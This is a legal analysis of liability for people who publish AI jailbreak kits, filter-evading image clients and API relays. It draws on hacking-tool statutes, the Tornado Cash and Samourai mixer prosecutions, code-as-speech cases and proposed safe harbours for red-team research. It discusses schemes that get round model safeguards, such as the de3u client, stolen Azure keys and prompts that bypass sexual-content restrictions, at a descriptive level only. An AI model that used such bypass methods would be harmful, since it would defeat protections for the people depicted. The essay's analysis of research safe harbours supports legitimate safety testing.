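Someone who publishes a jailbreak kit intends to defeat a safeguard, but is liable for aiding and abetting only if somebody uses the output to harm a person or infringe a right. A general collection of prompts, published with notes on which models resist them, serves researchers and curious users as well as criminals, and its author usually doesn't know of any particular misuse. A kit that promises sexual pictures of a named actress identifies both the wrong and the victim. If someone then uses it to make and circulate such pictures, the actress has a serious argument that the kit's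 author encouraged it.

The same reasoning applies to filter-evading clients, but design matters more because a program can automate most of the evasion for its user. If a client's examples, default settings and support replies all concern forbidden pictures of real people, an innocent explanation, such as protecting artists' prompts from rewriting, is hard to believe. Microsoft alleges that the person who controlled de3u's repository also held stolen keys. No court appears to have ruled on that allegation, but if true, it would be evidence of direct participation in the Azure scheme.

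## Can writing or sharing the tool be a crime?

The evidence of intent that matters in a civil suit can also support a criminal charge. Some countries make it an offence to supply a hacking tool, so a maintainer can be guilty before anyone uses the program. In the United States, prosecutors usually have to prove that the maintainer helped, or agreed to help, with someone else's crime. The closest US cases involving open-source maintainers concern mixers, programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from.

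### Laws against hacking tools

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, commits the countries that join it to outlaw producing, selling, distributing or otherwise making available a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" a computer crime such as illegal access. Article 6, which sets out this offence, also covers passwords and access codes if the supplier intends someone to use them for a computer crime. The person has to act "intentionally and without right". The article exempts tools that people make or share for another purpose, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

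The convention's explanatory report records a long argument over dual-use programs. The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected a rule that covered every program and relied on intent alone. They compromised on programs made "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

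British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, set out in *Computer misuse offences*, applies to "any article", including any program. A person commits one version of the offence by making, adapting or supplying an article "intending it to be used" for unauthorised access or certain other computer crimes. Another version requires only supplying the article "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. This version does not cover making or adapting, so it applies to a maintainer who publishes a program but not to an author who keeps it private. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3A has no express exception for security testing.

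The word "likely" is a problem because a maintainer with thousands of users can be almost certain that some of them are criminals, whatever the program does. If the offence requires only a belief that somebody will probably misuse the program, it covers most popular security tools. The Crown Prosecution Service takes a narrower approach in its guidance. It tells prosecutors to look for criminal intent when a program has both lawful and criminal uses, and to consider whether the program is widely available and has many legitimate users. But the guidance is a policy on whom to charge, and a maintainer cannot use it as a defence in court.

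Adam Mudd was easier to prosecute. He wrote a program that knocked websites offline, and he charged other people to use it. He pleaded guilty to several offences, including one under section 3A, and an English court jailed him in 2017.

Germany adopted its own offence in 2007. Section 202c of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares for unauthorised access or interception by making, obtaining or distributing "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence" (in translation). German security professionals objected that a program has no purpose apart from what people do with it. Three people, including the head of a security company and a university teacher, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

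In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because the three faced no real risk of prosecution, but its reasons narrowed the offence considerably. Someone must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for crime, and that intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. The section does not cover a program that is merely suitable for crime.

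Suppose a maintainer publishes a relay for hobbyists, then learns that thieves are loading it with stolen keys. The maintainer disapproves but keeps publishing it. Under the German Constitutional Court's reading, this is not an offence in Germany, because nobody designed the relay for theft. Article 6 would probably not require a country to punish it either. In Britain the maintainer could be guilty, because believing that a crime is likely can be enough, even if the maintainer doesn't want it to happen.

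All of these offences depend on an underlying computer crime, and breaking a provider's terms is not always one. American courts have narrowed what counts as unauthorised access, as the civil cases show. The British definition is broader: access is unauthorised if the person has no consent to "access of the kind in question" from anyone entitled to control it. A prosecutor could argue that a provider that refuses customers in a certain country has not consented to their access through a stranger's account. This argument is untested for AI services, but it makes an account-sharing relay riskier to publish in Britain than in the United States.

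### Helping a crime under American law

Under Section 2 of the federal criminal code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. Conspiracy requires two or more people to agree to commit a crime. Under the general conspiracy statute, at least one of them must also do something to carry out the agreement.

Two Supreme Court cases address when a supplier who knows about a buyer's crime becomes part of a conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar and other supplies that ended up with illegal distillers. The Court held that a supplier does not join a conspiracy merely by knowing what a buyer will do with the goods. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company had sold a country doctor far more morphine than any practice could need. The Court upheld the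 company's conviction because its conduct showed that it had a stake in the doctor's illegal trade.

A third statute, on fraud with access devices, is the basis for some of the racketeering allegations in Microsoft's Azure lawsuit. Congress defined an access device to include a code, an account number "or other means of account access" that can be used to obtain something of value, which fits a paid API key well. It is a crime to use or traffic in stolen access devices "knowingly and with intent to defraud" if the person obtains at least $1,000 in a year. An operator who sells access through stolen keys fits the offense. A maintainer whose repository contains no keys does not traffic in them, so a prosecutor would again have to prove aiding or conspiracy.

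Prosecutors have won a conviction this way against a developer of dual-use software. Taylor Huddleston, of Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which let its user control another computer remotely. Network administrators use similar programs every day, but Huddleston sold his on a forum popular with hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted intending that some buyers would use the program illegally. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much his choice of forum proved about his intent.

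Trafficking in circumvention tools can also be criminal, but only if the supplier acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. In 2002 a California jury acquitted ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sold a program for removing restrictions from e-books. The judge had told the jurors they could convict only if the company knew it was breaking the law. A volunteer who earns nothing does not commit this offence, though sponsorship from resellers might count as financial gain.

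### The Tornado Cash trial

Tornado Cash is a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount of cryptocurrency in a pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the earlier deposits, without revealing which. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain by themselves. In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the pools, but they kept developing the website that many people used to access them.

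American prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (2025), Storm and his partners built the core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million. They continued after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for a theft whose proceeds were passing through the mixer.

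Storm's lawyers replied that it is not a crime to build a neutral tool while knowing that some people will misuse it. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that they compared Tornado Cash to an encrypted messaging app or a hammer, and argued that most of the money that passed through it had no link to crime.

In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two charges. The conviction is of limited use in predicting what would happen to an AI maintainer, because it rests on a law against transmitting funds "known to the defendant to have been derived from a criminal offense", and no similar law applies to passing on prompts. A charge over an AI tool would look more like the laundering conspiracy, one of the two charges the jury could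 not agree on, where prosecutors had to prove an agreement to help with a crime.

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction. According to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports him, his motion distinguishes failing to prevent a bad act from agreeing to assist it. He also cited *Cox v. Sony Music*. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) reports the prosecutors' reply that Cox had discouraged infringement, while Storm's response to crime was "window dressing at best". They said Storm told theft victims he had little control over the protocol, although he and his partners made more than 250 changes to its infrastructure during the period covered by the charges.

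Those changes are the part of the case most like ordinary open-source maintenance. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that at a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked a prosecutor, Ben Arad, whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to say yes, because honest users' money makes criminals' money harder to trace. Failla told him he had been doing better before he started talking. By Arad's reasoning, an improvement for lawful users also helps launderers.

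Failla also asked when Storm's conduct had become criminal. According to Atlas21's *Tornado Cash, Roman Storm acquittal hearing*, the prosecution answered that "every step taken in furtherance of that service was a criminal act", and that Storm could have avoided liability by shutting the service down or withdrawing once he knew of the crimes. *Vegas 2026* (L33tz, 2026) quotes Failla as saying she would be concerned if the theory was that "merely keeping the business afloat" with such knowledge was enough. She warned the lawyers not to predict her ruling from her questions.

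The prosecution's theory would create legal risk for maintainers of any software popular with criminals, since a security fix furthers the project. The argument that Storm lied to victims about how much control he had is narrower and more convincing, because it concerns what he did after particular people asked for help.

Prosecutors had asked for an October 2026 retrial on the two unresolved charges. MLex's *Tornado Cash founder's retrial delayed to April 2027* reports that the April date was set while Failla was still considering the acquittal motion.

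### The Dutch conviction and the sanctions ruling

Alexey Pertsev, another founder, fared worse in the Netherlands, where a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that the contracts ran automatically and that he could not control what users did with them. The judges replied that the founders had chosen to build the service that way, without barriers to criminal money. Dutch law also defines intent more broadly than American conspiracy law does, because it includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that a crime will follow. DL News reported in April 2026 that Pertsev was appealing.

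The founders' lack of control mattered more in a dispute over sanctions. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, barring Americans from using it, and six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit held in November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" the Treasury could sanction, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but the criminal case continued, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) notes.

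The ruling and the prosecution are compatible because Storm's charges concern what people did in connection with the contracts, such as running a website and promoting the service. An AI maintainer similarly can't control copies that people have already downloaded, but has full control over the next release.

### Writing code, running a service and taking fees

Besides publishing the code for Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin program with a built-in mixer, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran the servers that coordinated the mixing and charged fees for it. Prosecutors also had statements in which the two tried to attract criminal customers. In July 2025 both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a money transmitting business that handled criminal proceeds, and prosecutors dropped the more serious laundering charge. Rodriguez later received five years in prison and Hill received four.

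An older mixer, Bitcoin Fog, was a more conventional service that held its customers' money. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Bitcoin Fog's operator, Roman Sterlingov.

| Mixer | What the defendants ran | Who controlled the deposits | Income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | A website and other infrastructure around automatic contracts | Users, through contracts nobody could change | More than $12 million, according to prosecutors | One US conviction under challenge; one Dutch conviction under appeal |
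| Samourai Wallet | Servers that coordinated the mixing | Users | Fees | Two guilty pleas |
| Bitcoin Fog | The whole service | The service | Fees | Conviction upheld on appeal |

Prosecutors did not need to show that the defendants held anyone's money. But all of these defendants ran something and earned money from it, so the cases offer little guidance on a volunteer who uploads code and has no part in its use. A relay operator who charges by the token is much like the Samourai developers. A maintainer who takes a fixed sponsorship and runs no server is much less like them, though a prosecutor could present regular updates and sponsors' money as the same pattern on a smaller scale.

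### What the Justice Department now promises

The Justice Department has since tried to reassure programmers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of its Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He added that aiding and abetting and conspiracy both require specific intent, so a person who contributes to an open-source project without intending to assist a crime is not criminally liable. He also said the department would not approve new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on where software is truly decentralised, only automates transfers between users, and gives no third party control over their assets.

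Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, repeated the message with a qualification in April 2026, saying the department would not charge developers who are not "helping and knowing" that somebody uses their work for crime. L33tz, a critic of the prosecutions, points out how little may count as knowing. The evidence against Storm included emails from strangers about misuse, his searches for news of well-known hacks, and messages sharing his worries with colleagues. If such evidence were enough, a maintainer who read that hackers were using a relay and discussed it with a co-author would be worse off than one who did neither.

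Galeotti's account of intent applies to any crime, so an AI maintainer could fairly quote it to a prosecutor. But the promises concern digital assets, and a later administration can withdraw them. They also do not bind state or foreign prosecutors.

### Bills to protect developers

Congress has considered turning part of this policy into law. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act (BRCA), which senators later added to a larger cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act, would stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot move users' assets. *The BRCA Is Ready to Become Law*, by Coin Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that the test is whether a person has the legal right or "unilateral ability" to carry out transactions with those assets.

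A separate House bill, the *Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act*, would amend the criminal statute under which Storm was convicted. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Code Is Not a Crime Moment* (2026), the bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026.

Prosecutors' associations opposed the developer provision in the Clarity Act. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) reports that the National Sheriffs' Association had called the provision's wording "terrible policy" but became neutral shortly before the vote. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026. Much of the opposition concerned President Trump's cryptocurrency interests rather than programmers. The bill was still pending in late October,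 according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

Even if the bill passes, it will not protect the maintainer of an AI relay, because it covers only money transmitting. A legislature might be able to apply the same idea to AI tools by exempting maintainers who have no control over users' accounts or traffic, while leaving operators liable. That exemption would also cover someone who publishes a tool built only for crime, unless the law dealt separately with purpose.

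### Britain's offence for AI image tools

Britain has proposed an offence that depends on a tool's purpose. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence would be five years. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the end of 2025, so the offence was not in force then.

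Existing British law covered images of abuse, including computer-generated ones. It did not clearly cover a model that someone had fine-tuned on such images but that contained none itself. Police could find such a model on a suspect's computer and have no offence to charge unless they also found its output. The new offence addresses this gap and doesn't require proof that anyone has used the tool.

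The words "made or adapted" exclude general-purpose image models from the offence, even though people can misuse them. Without those words, possessing almost any capable open-weight image model could be a crime. The wording is still open to dispute for software with several purposes, such as a client that removes every filter at once. Its maintainer can say that it is for art and adult fiction, unless it comes with a preset for making abuse images.

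### Criminal risk for AI maintainers

The maintainer of a plain gateway faces little criminal risk, because the tool isn't designed for unauthorised access. Only the British "likely to be used" test leaves much doubt, because there are public reports of thieves using gateways. A prosecutor who took that test literally would also have to charge the developers of many ordinary network tools.

An account-sharing relay carries more risk, mostly for its operator. Besides using the laws on stolen keys, prosecutors could charge wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a deal can be wire fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause the other side a financial loss. A relay operator who opens hundreds of accounts under false names, in countries the provider accepts, might fit that theory if the lies mattered to the provider and the AI service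 counts as property. The maintainer would be liable only if they knew of the deception and meant to assist it. A feature that registers accounts under invented identities would be much better evidence of that knowledge and intent than one that divides a subscription's bill among its users.

Hacking-tool laws fit jailbreak kits poorly because the person typing the prompt usually has permission to use the model. The maintainer's risk comes from what users do with the answers. In the United States, a prosecutor must prove that the author intended to assist a crime, and a general collection of prompts is seldom evidence of that. England has a broader offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which can apply to a person who assists a crime believing it will happen, even if it never does. The Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably, and an author who published jailbreaks so that providers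 could fix them would have a good claim to it.

Once in force, the British image-tool offence can cover a filter-evading client if its maker adapted it for child abuse images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime, in many cases, to publish a sexual fake of an adult without that person's consent. The Act punishes the people who publish the images, so prosecutors who charged the client's maintainer would have to prove that the maintainer intended to help them.

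In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had written instructions that got around the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. They appealed. Because they ran a paid service, the case is closer to Samourai Wallet than to a free repository of prompts.

The Azure image scheme could still lead to criminal charges in the United States, though Microsoft has reported no arrests. If prosecutors bring charges, they can build a conventional theft and fraud case on the stolen keys, and may never need to argue that publishing the relay was a crime.

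## Is publishing the tool protected as speech or as research?

A maintainer who is sued or prosecuted in the United States can argue that a program is speech and that the First Amendment limits how far the law can punish its publication. The amendment restrains legislatures and prosecutors, and courts also apply it in civil suits. It does not restrain AI providers, because they are private companies, so a provider can close a maintainer's account even if the speech defence would succeed in court.

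### Encryption code in the 1990s

American export rules once required a licence to publish encryption software online, and two professors challenged them. One, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish the code for an encryption method he had devised. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and other software usually translates it into object code for the machine. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. It expressed no view on object code. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

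Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to teach people how computers work. The trial judge ruled against him, finding that source code was not expressive enough to be protected. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Martin's opinion said that code could be speech and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules Junger challenged were lawful, so the ruling did not establish that he had a right to post his programs.

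### The DVD program

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he met online wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. He apparently wanted to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put the program on his website with an article about it. He said leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight film studios sued him under section 1201's ban on trafficking, and the trial judge ordered him to take the code down.

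The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001). It agreed that code, even object code, is speech if a person can learn something from it. But unlike a recipe, which a cook must read and follow, a program can take effect at the click of a mouse. The court therefore treated code as part speech and part function, and asked which part the law was regulating.

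If a law targets what speech communicates, the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means available. A law aimed only at what code does faces an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny, which has three requirements:

- The law serves a substantial government interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The law does not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

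The ban on DeCSS survived intermediate scrutiny. Preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial government interest, and the ban would have applied even if no human could read the program. Newman compared it to a ban on skeleton keys, including any engraved with a slogan. Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option, and Corley had suggested no way to publish the code without also distributing a working tool.

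The court also endorsed the trial judge's reasoning on causation. Although a program harms nobody until someone runs it, the judge thought it was only rational to assume that people would use a published tool for bypassing access controls. That reasoning is convincing for DeCSS, which anyone with a DVD could use, but less so for a relay, which does not work without accounts and a server.

*Corley* allows Congress to restrict a tool because of its function, but a provider still needs a law that covers the tool. The three requirements would be harder to meet for some AI tools than for DeCSS. A ban on programs that test stolen API keys serves an obvious interest, but a ban on all software that pools credentials would cover plain gateways that thousands of ordinary companies use, and a court could well find that it burdened too much lawful code. The government would also struggle to show a substantial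 interest if the only aim was to help a company enforce its sales regions, though it might argue national security.

### Instructions written to help a crime

English text can lose protection too. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered three people after following a mail-order manual on contract killing. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin agreed that it had meant to attract and assist criminals and that the book had helped this killer.

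In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin from the claim. Judge Luttig explained that people may advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, but detailed help with a crime is not advocacy. He relied partly on *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which the Ninth Circuit denied protection to people who had distributed a computer program for recording and analysing illegal sports bets. The court called the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity".

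Luttig also accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse. Otherwise, anyone who published useful information to a large audience, as most maintainers do, would risk a lawsuit over what a few readers did with it. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a tool believed "likely" to help a crime, even if the supplier doesn't want the crime to happen. An American version of that offence might fail under the First Amendment.

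*Rice* binds the federal court in Virginia where Microsoft brought its Azure suit, but few defendants will concede as much as Paladin did. No jury considered the case. The publishers' association IBPA recounts in *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* that the Supreme Court declined to intervene, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

### Files for printing guns

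Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to provide anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer with code that can program a printer to make a gun. The company sued and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, by the company's lawyer (Flores, 2026), reproduces Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion.

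Krause agreed with the earlier courts that code can be speech, but held that nobody should assume it is. If code is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, the First Amendment does not apply, so the government does not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Courts must look at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything.

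The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what the files expressed or did. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, calls the ruling both a new test and a new obstacle.

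Flores argues that requiring publishers to prove that each file is expressive conflicts with rulings in other circuits. According to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the company asked the justices in August to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices have not yet announced whether they will take it.

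An open-source maintainer should find Krause's test easier to meet than Defense Distributed did. A public project usually has comments explaining the code, arguments between contributors about its design, and sometimes academic papers that build on it. A maintainer who releases a program without its source code has much less evidence to offer.

### A jailbreak prompt and a running relay

A jailbreak prompt in plain English is closer to protected speech than a running relay is. Anyone can read the prompt and may learn from it how a model's training fails. A relay operator is running a service, usually for money. A law against doing that with stolen keys regulates conduct, and it applies to the operator even though the requests consist of words.

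The prompt is not completely protected, because it also works rather like a program. *Corley* distinguished code from recipes because a recipe needs a person to understand it, but a user can paste a prompt into a chatbot without reading it. Some jailbreaks are strings of seemingly random characters that teach a reader almost nothing. Krause asks who is communicating with whom. The prompt is addressed to people on a project page, but to a machine in the chat box. *Corley* does not protect communication with a computer as such, so publishing a prompt is better protected than using it.

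Relay source code falls somewhere in between. Other programmers can learn from it how a provider's service works, but most people who download it probably just want to install it.

The author's purpose can change whether the prompt is protected. If it was written to help a particular buyer make sexual images of a real person, it loses its protection under *Rice*, however readable the text is. A good purpose is less help to the relay's operator. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), which Luttig cited, a man had spoken at seminars protesting against the tax laws. The Ninth Circuit held that he could raise a First Amendment defence where he had criticised those laws in general terms, but not where he had helped people file false returns. Similarly, a relay operator who sincerely opposes regional restrictions could criticise them freely and still be liable for using stolen accounts to get around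 them.

The government's purpose matters too. A court can discuss what DeCSS does without considering its content, but a prompt affects a model only through its content. A law against publishing jailbreak prompts would look much more like a ban on content, so the government would probably have to meet the stricter test. The government could reply that it is concerned only with the prompt's effect on the model. No American court appears to have decided this question, and judges may not have to decide it in section 1201 cases if they follow the Copyright Office's view that such prompts don't circumvent anything.

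### Why safety testers need jailbreak kits

Researchers publish jailbreaks because they can only find out whether a model will refuse a dangerous request by trying to make it comply, which security specialists call red teaming. A shared kit lets them run the same attacks on several models, compare the results, and retest after a provider announces a fix. Without one, outsiders have to rely on companies' own reports, which *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes as largely impossible to reproduce. Independent testers had already found that safeguards could fail when people wrote in less common languages or used ordinary persuasion techniques.

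*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a paper on how to judge the harm in such tests, cites HarmBench, a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' ability to refuse them. Microsoft released its own open-source framework, PyRIT, in 2024 to help people find risks in generative models. Both function as jailbreak kits. A rule that made every such kit unlawful would cover Microsoft as well as the people it is suing over de3u.

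### Does the risk deter research?

When researchers told the 2024 copyright rulemaking that legal risk discouraged their work, the Register saw no specific project that section 1201 had stopped. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom do this research themselves, give more detail. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. One artist lost several accounts while showing that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted characters and scenes. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses. Other researchers said they chose milder subjects, such as text rather than images, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many preferred models they could download, because no provider could cut off their access.

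Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations, and the authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never started. This is a partial answer to the Register, since an abandoned idea leaves no record. But the same could be said of any alleged deterrent, so the evidence is weak on how much work the public has lost, though it is good evidence that providers suspend honest researchers and that some researchers change their plans.

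The penalties they describe are mostly lost accounts rather than lawsuits, but there is reason to fear legal action too. OpenAI answered *The New York Times*' copyright suit partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes two older cases. Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a protection system for digital music, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings. Prosecutors charged Dmitry Sklyarov, the programmer at the centre of the ElcomSoft case.

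### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

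A maintainer can rely on this policy only in part. It protects testers who access a computer, but offers little to someone who publishes a tool without testing anything. The term "security flaw" may not cover a chatbot that writes racist jokes or bad medical advice. Like the department's promises to cryptocurrency developers, the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and it does not stop a provider from suing.

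A provider's permission also does not make every test legal. Longpre and colleagues point out that deliberately generating certain images is a crime in some places, even when done for red teaming. They recommend that governments provide their own protection for such tests, because a provider cannot waive the law.

### What providers have offered

Longpre and colleagues asked providers for two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a provider would agree not to sue over good-faith research under section 1201, to treat that research as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, it would agree not to penalise researchers' accounts and to allow appeals against mistaken suspensions. Universities or non-profits could also approve researchers, give them access through the institution's own keys, and take responsibility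 for any misuse.

In return, researchers would test only agreed systems, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details secret for about 90 days. The provider would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith, although Anthropic and Meta had it under their policies at the time.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the authors thought the wording still left its coverage somewhat unclear. Progress elsewhere was slow, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

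In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and to cover AI safety as well as conventional security. It benefits researchers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, was still urging developers to offer safe harbours without waiting for legislation.

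Even a generous safe harbour suits testers better than maintainers. One provider's promise not to sue does not bind its competitors, and a kit may contain attacks on all of them. The promise also does not prevent a victim from suing. The 90-day rule is hard to follow in open development, since adding a new jailbreak to a public repository discloses it to everyone at once. A maintainer who wants the protection would have to keep new attacks private until the provider has had time to respond. Code hosts have separate rules on publishing exploits.

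### Research as a pretext

The obvious objection is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. A seller of abusive images can put "for research purposes" on a project page as easily as a university can. If courts or providers accepted the label, makers of jailbreak kits would quickly adopt it.

The proposed safe harbours therefore depend on conduct. Longpre and colleagues would let a court or reviewer decide afterwards whether a person had followed the rules, so an abuser would gain nothing by claiming protection in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* would withhold protection from people who misuse sensitive information or break other laws. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* does not count research done for extortion as good faith, and it advises people to ask before doing anything borderline. Conduct rules are also fairer to amateurs than a list of approved institutions, because a careful hobbyist can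 meet them.

Much of this conduct leaves evidence. A dated report shows whether the researcher told the provider before publishing, and account records show whose API keys were used in the tests. The published files show whether the author released only what others needed to check the result, or added presets for making forbidden pictures of named people. If Microsoft's allegations about stolen keys are true, the group behind de3u would not qualify for protection as researchers because it lacked authorized access, whatever it said about its motives.

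The checks are weaker against a patient liar, who can report each jailbreak, wait 90 days and then publish it for paying abusers. They also leave honest people with a hard choice when a provider cannot fix a flaw. A software company can usually patch a bug within 90 days, but a jailbreak may exploit something the model learned in training, which the provider may not be able to fix completely. In that case, a maintainer could publish the success rate and a description of the weakness, and give the working prompts only to testers who agree to similar limits. Other researchers would find the result harder to check, but far fewer abusers would have the prompts.

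## What happens when the code is taken down?

A company that objects to a published tool can ask the code host to remove it, without suing anyone. The request costs little, can work within days and can be made without knowing who the maintainer is. Many of the best-known AI tools are on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft also sells access to AI models, so it has a commercial interest in some of the projects that GitHub has to judge.

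### A takedown at GitHub, step by step

Under Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a host that removes infringing files after a proper notice is not liable for its users' infringement. This gives hosts a reason to cooperate, since damages can otherwise reach $150,000 for a single claim, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*.

A provider that finds its own code in a relay's repository can send GitHub a notice, sworn under penalty of perjury, that identifies the original work and the copied files. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but does not judge who is right. It then posts a redacted copy in a public archive and passes the notice to the maintainer.

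If the provider complains only about certain files, the maintainer has about one business day to change or delete them and tell GitHub. A maintainer who misses the deadline can ask for one more day. But if the provider claims that the whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it without first giving the maintainer a chance to make changes.

Forks belong to other people, who may have changed the code. Since the 2014 reforms in *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub has not automatically disabled forks along with the original, so a claimant has to list the ones it objects to. In a network of more than 100 repositories, however, GitHub may disable them all if the claimant states that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes "all or most" infringe to the same extent as the original.

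A maintainer who thinks the notice was a mistake can send a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the project unless the claimant sues. This is a hard step for a pseudonymous volunteer, because the statute requires a name, an address and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and GitHub may give the claimant the unredacted counter-notice. Some maintainers with a good defence will presumably prefer to lose the repository.

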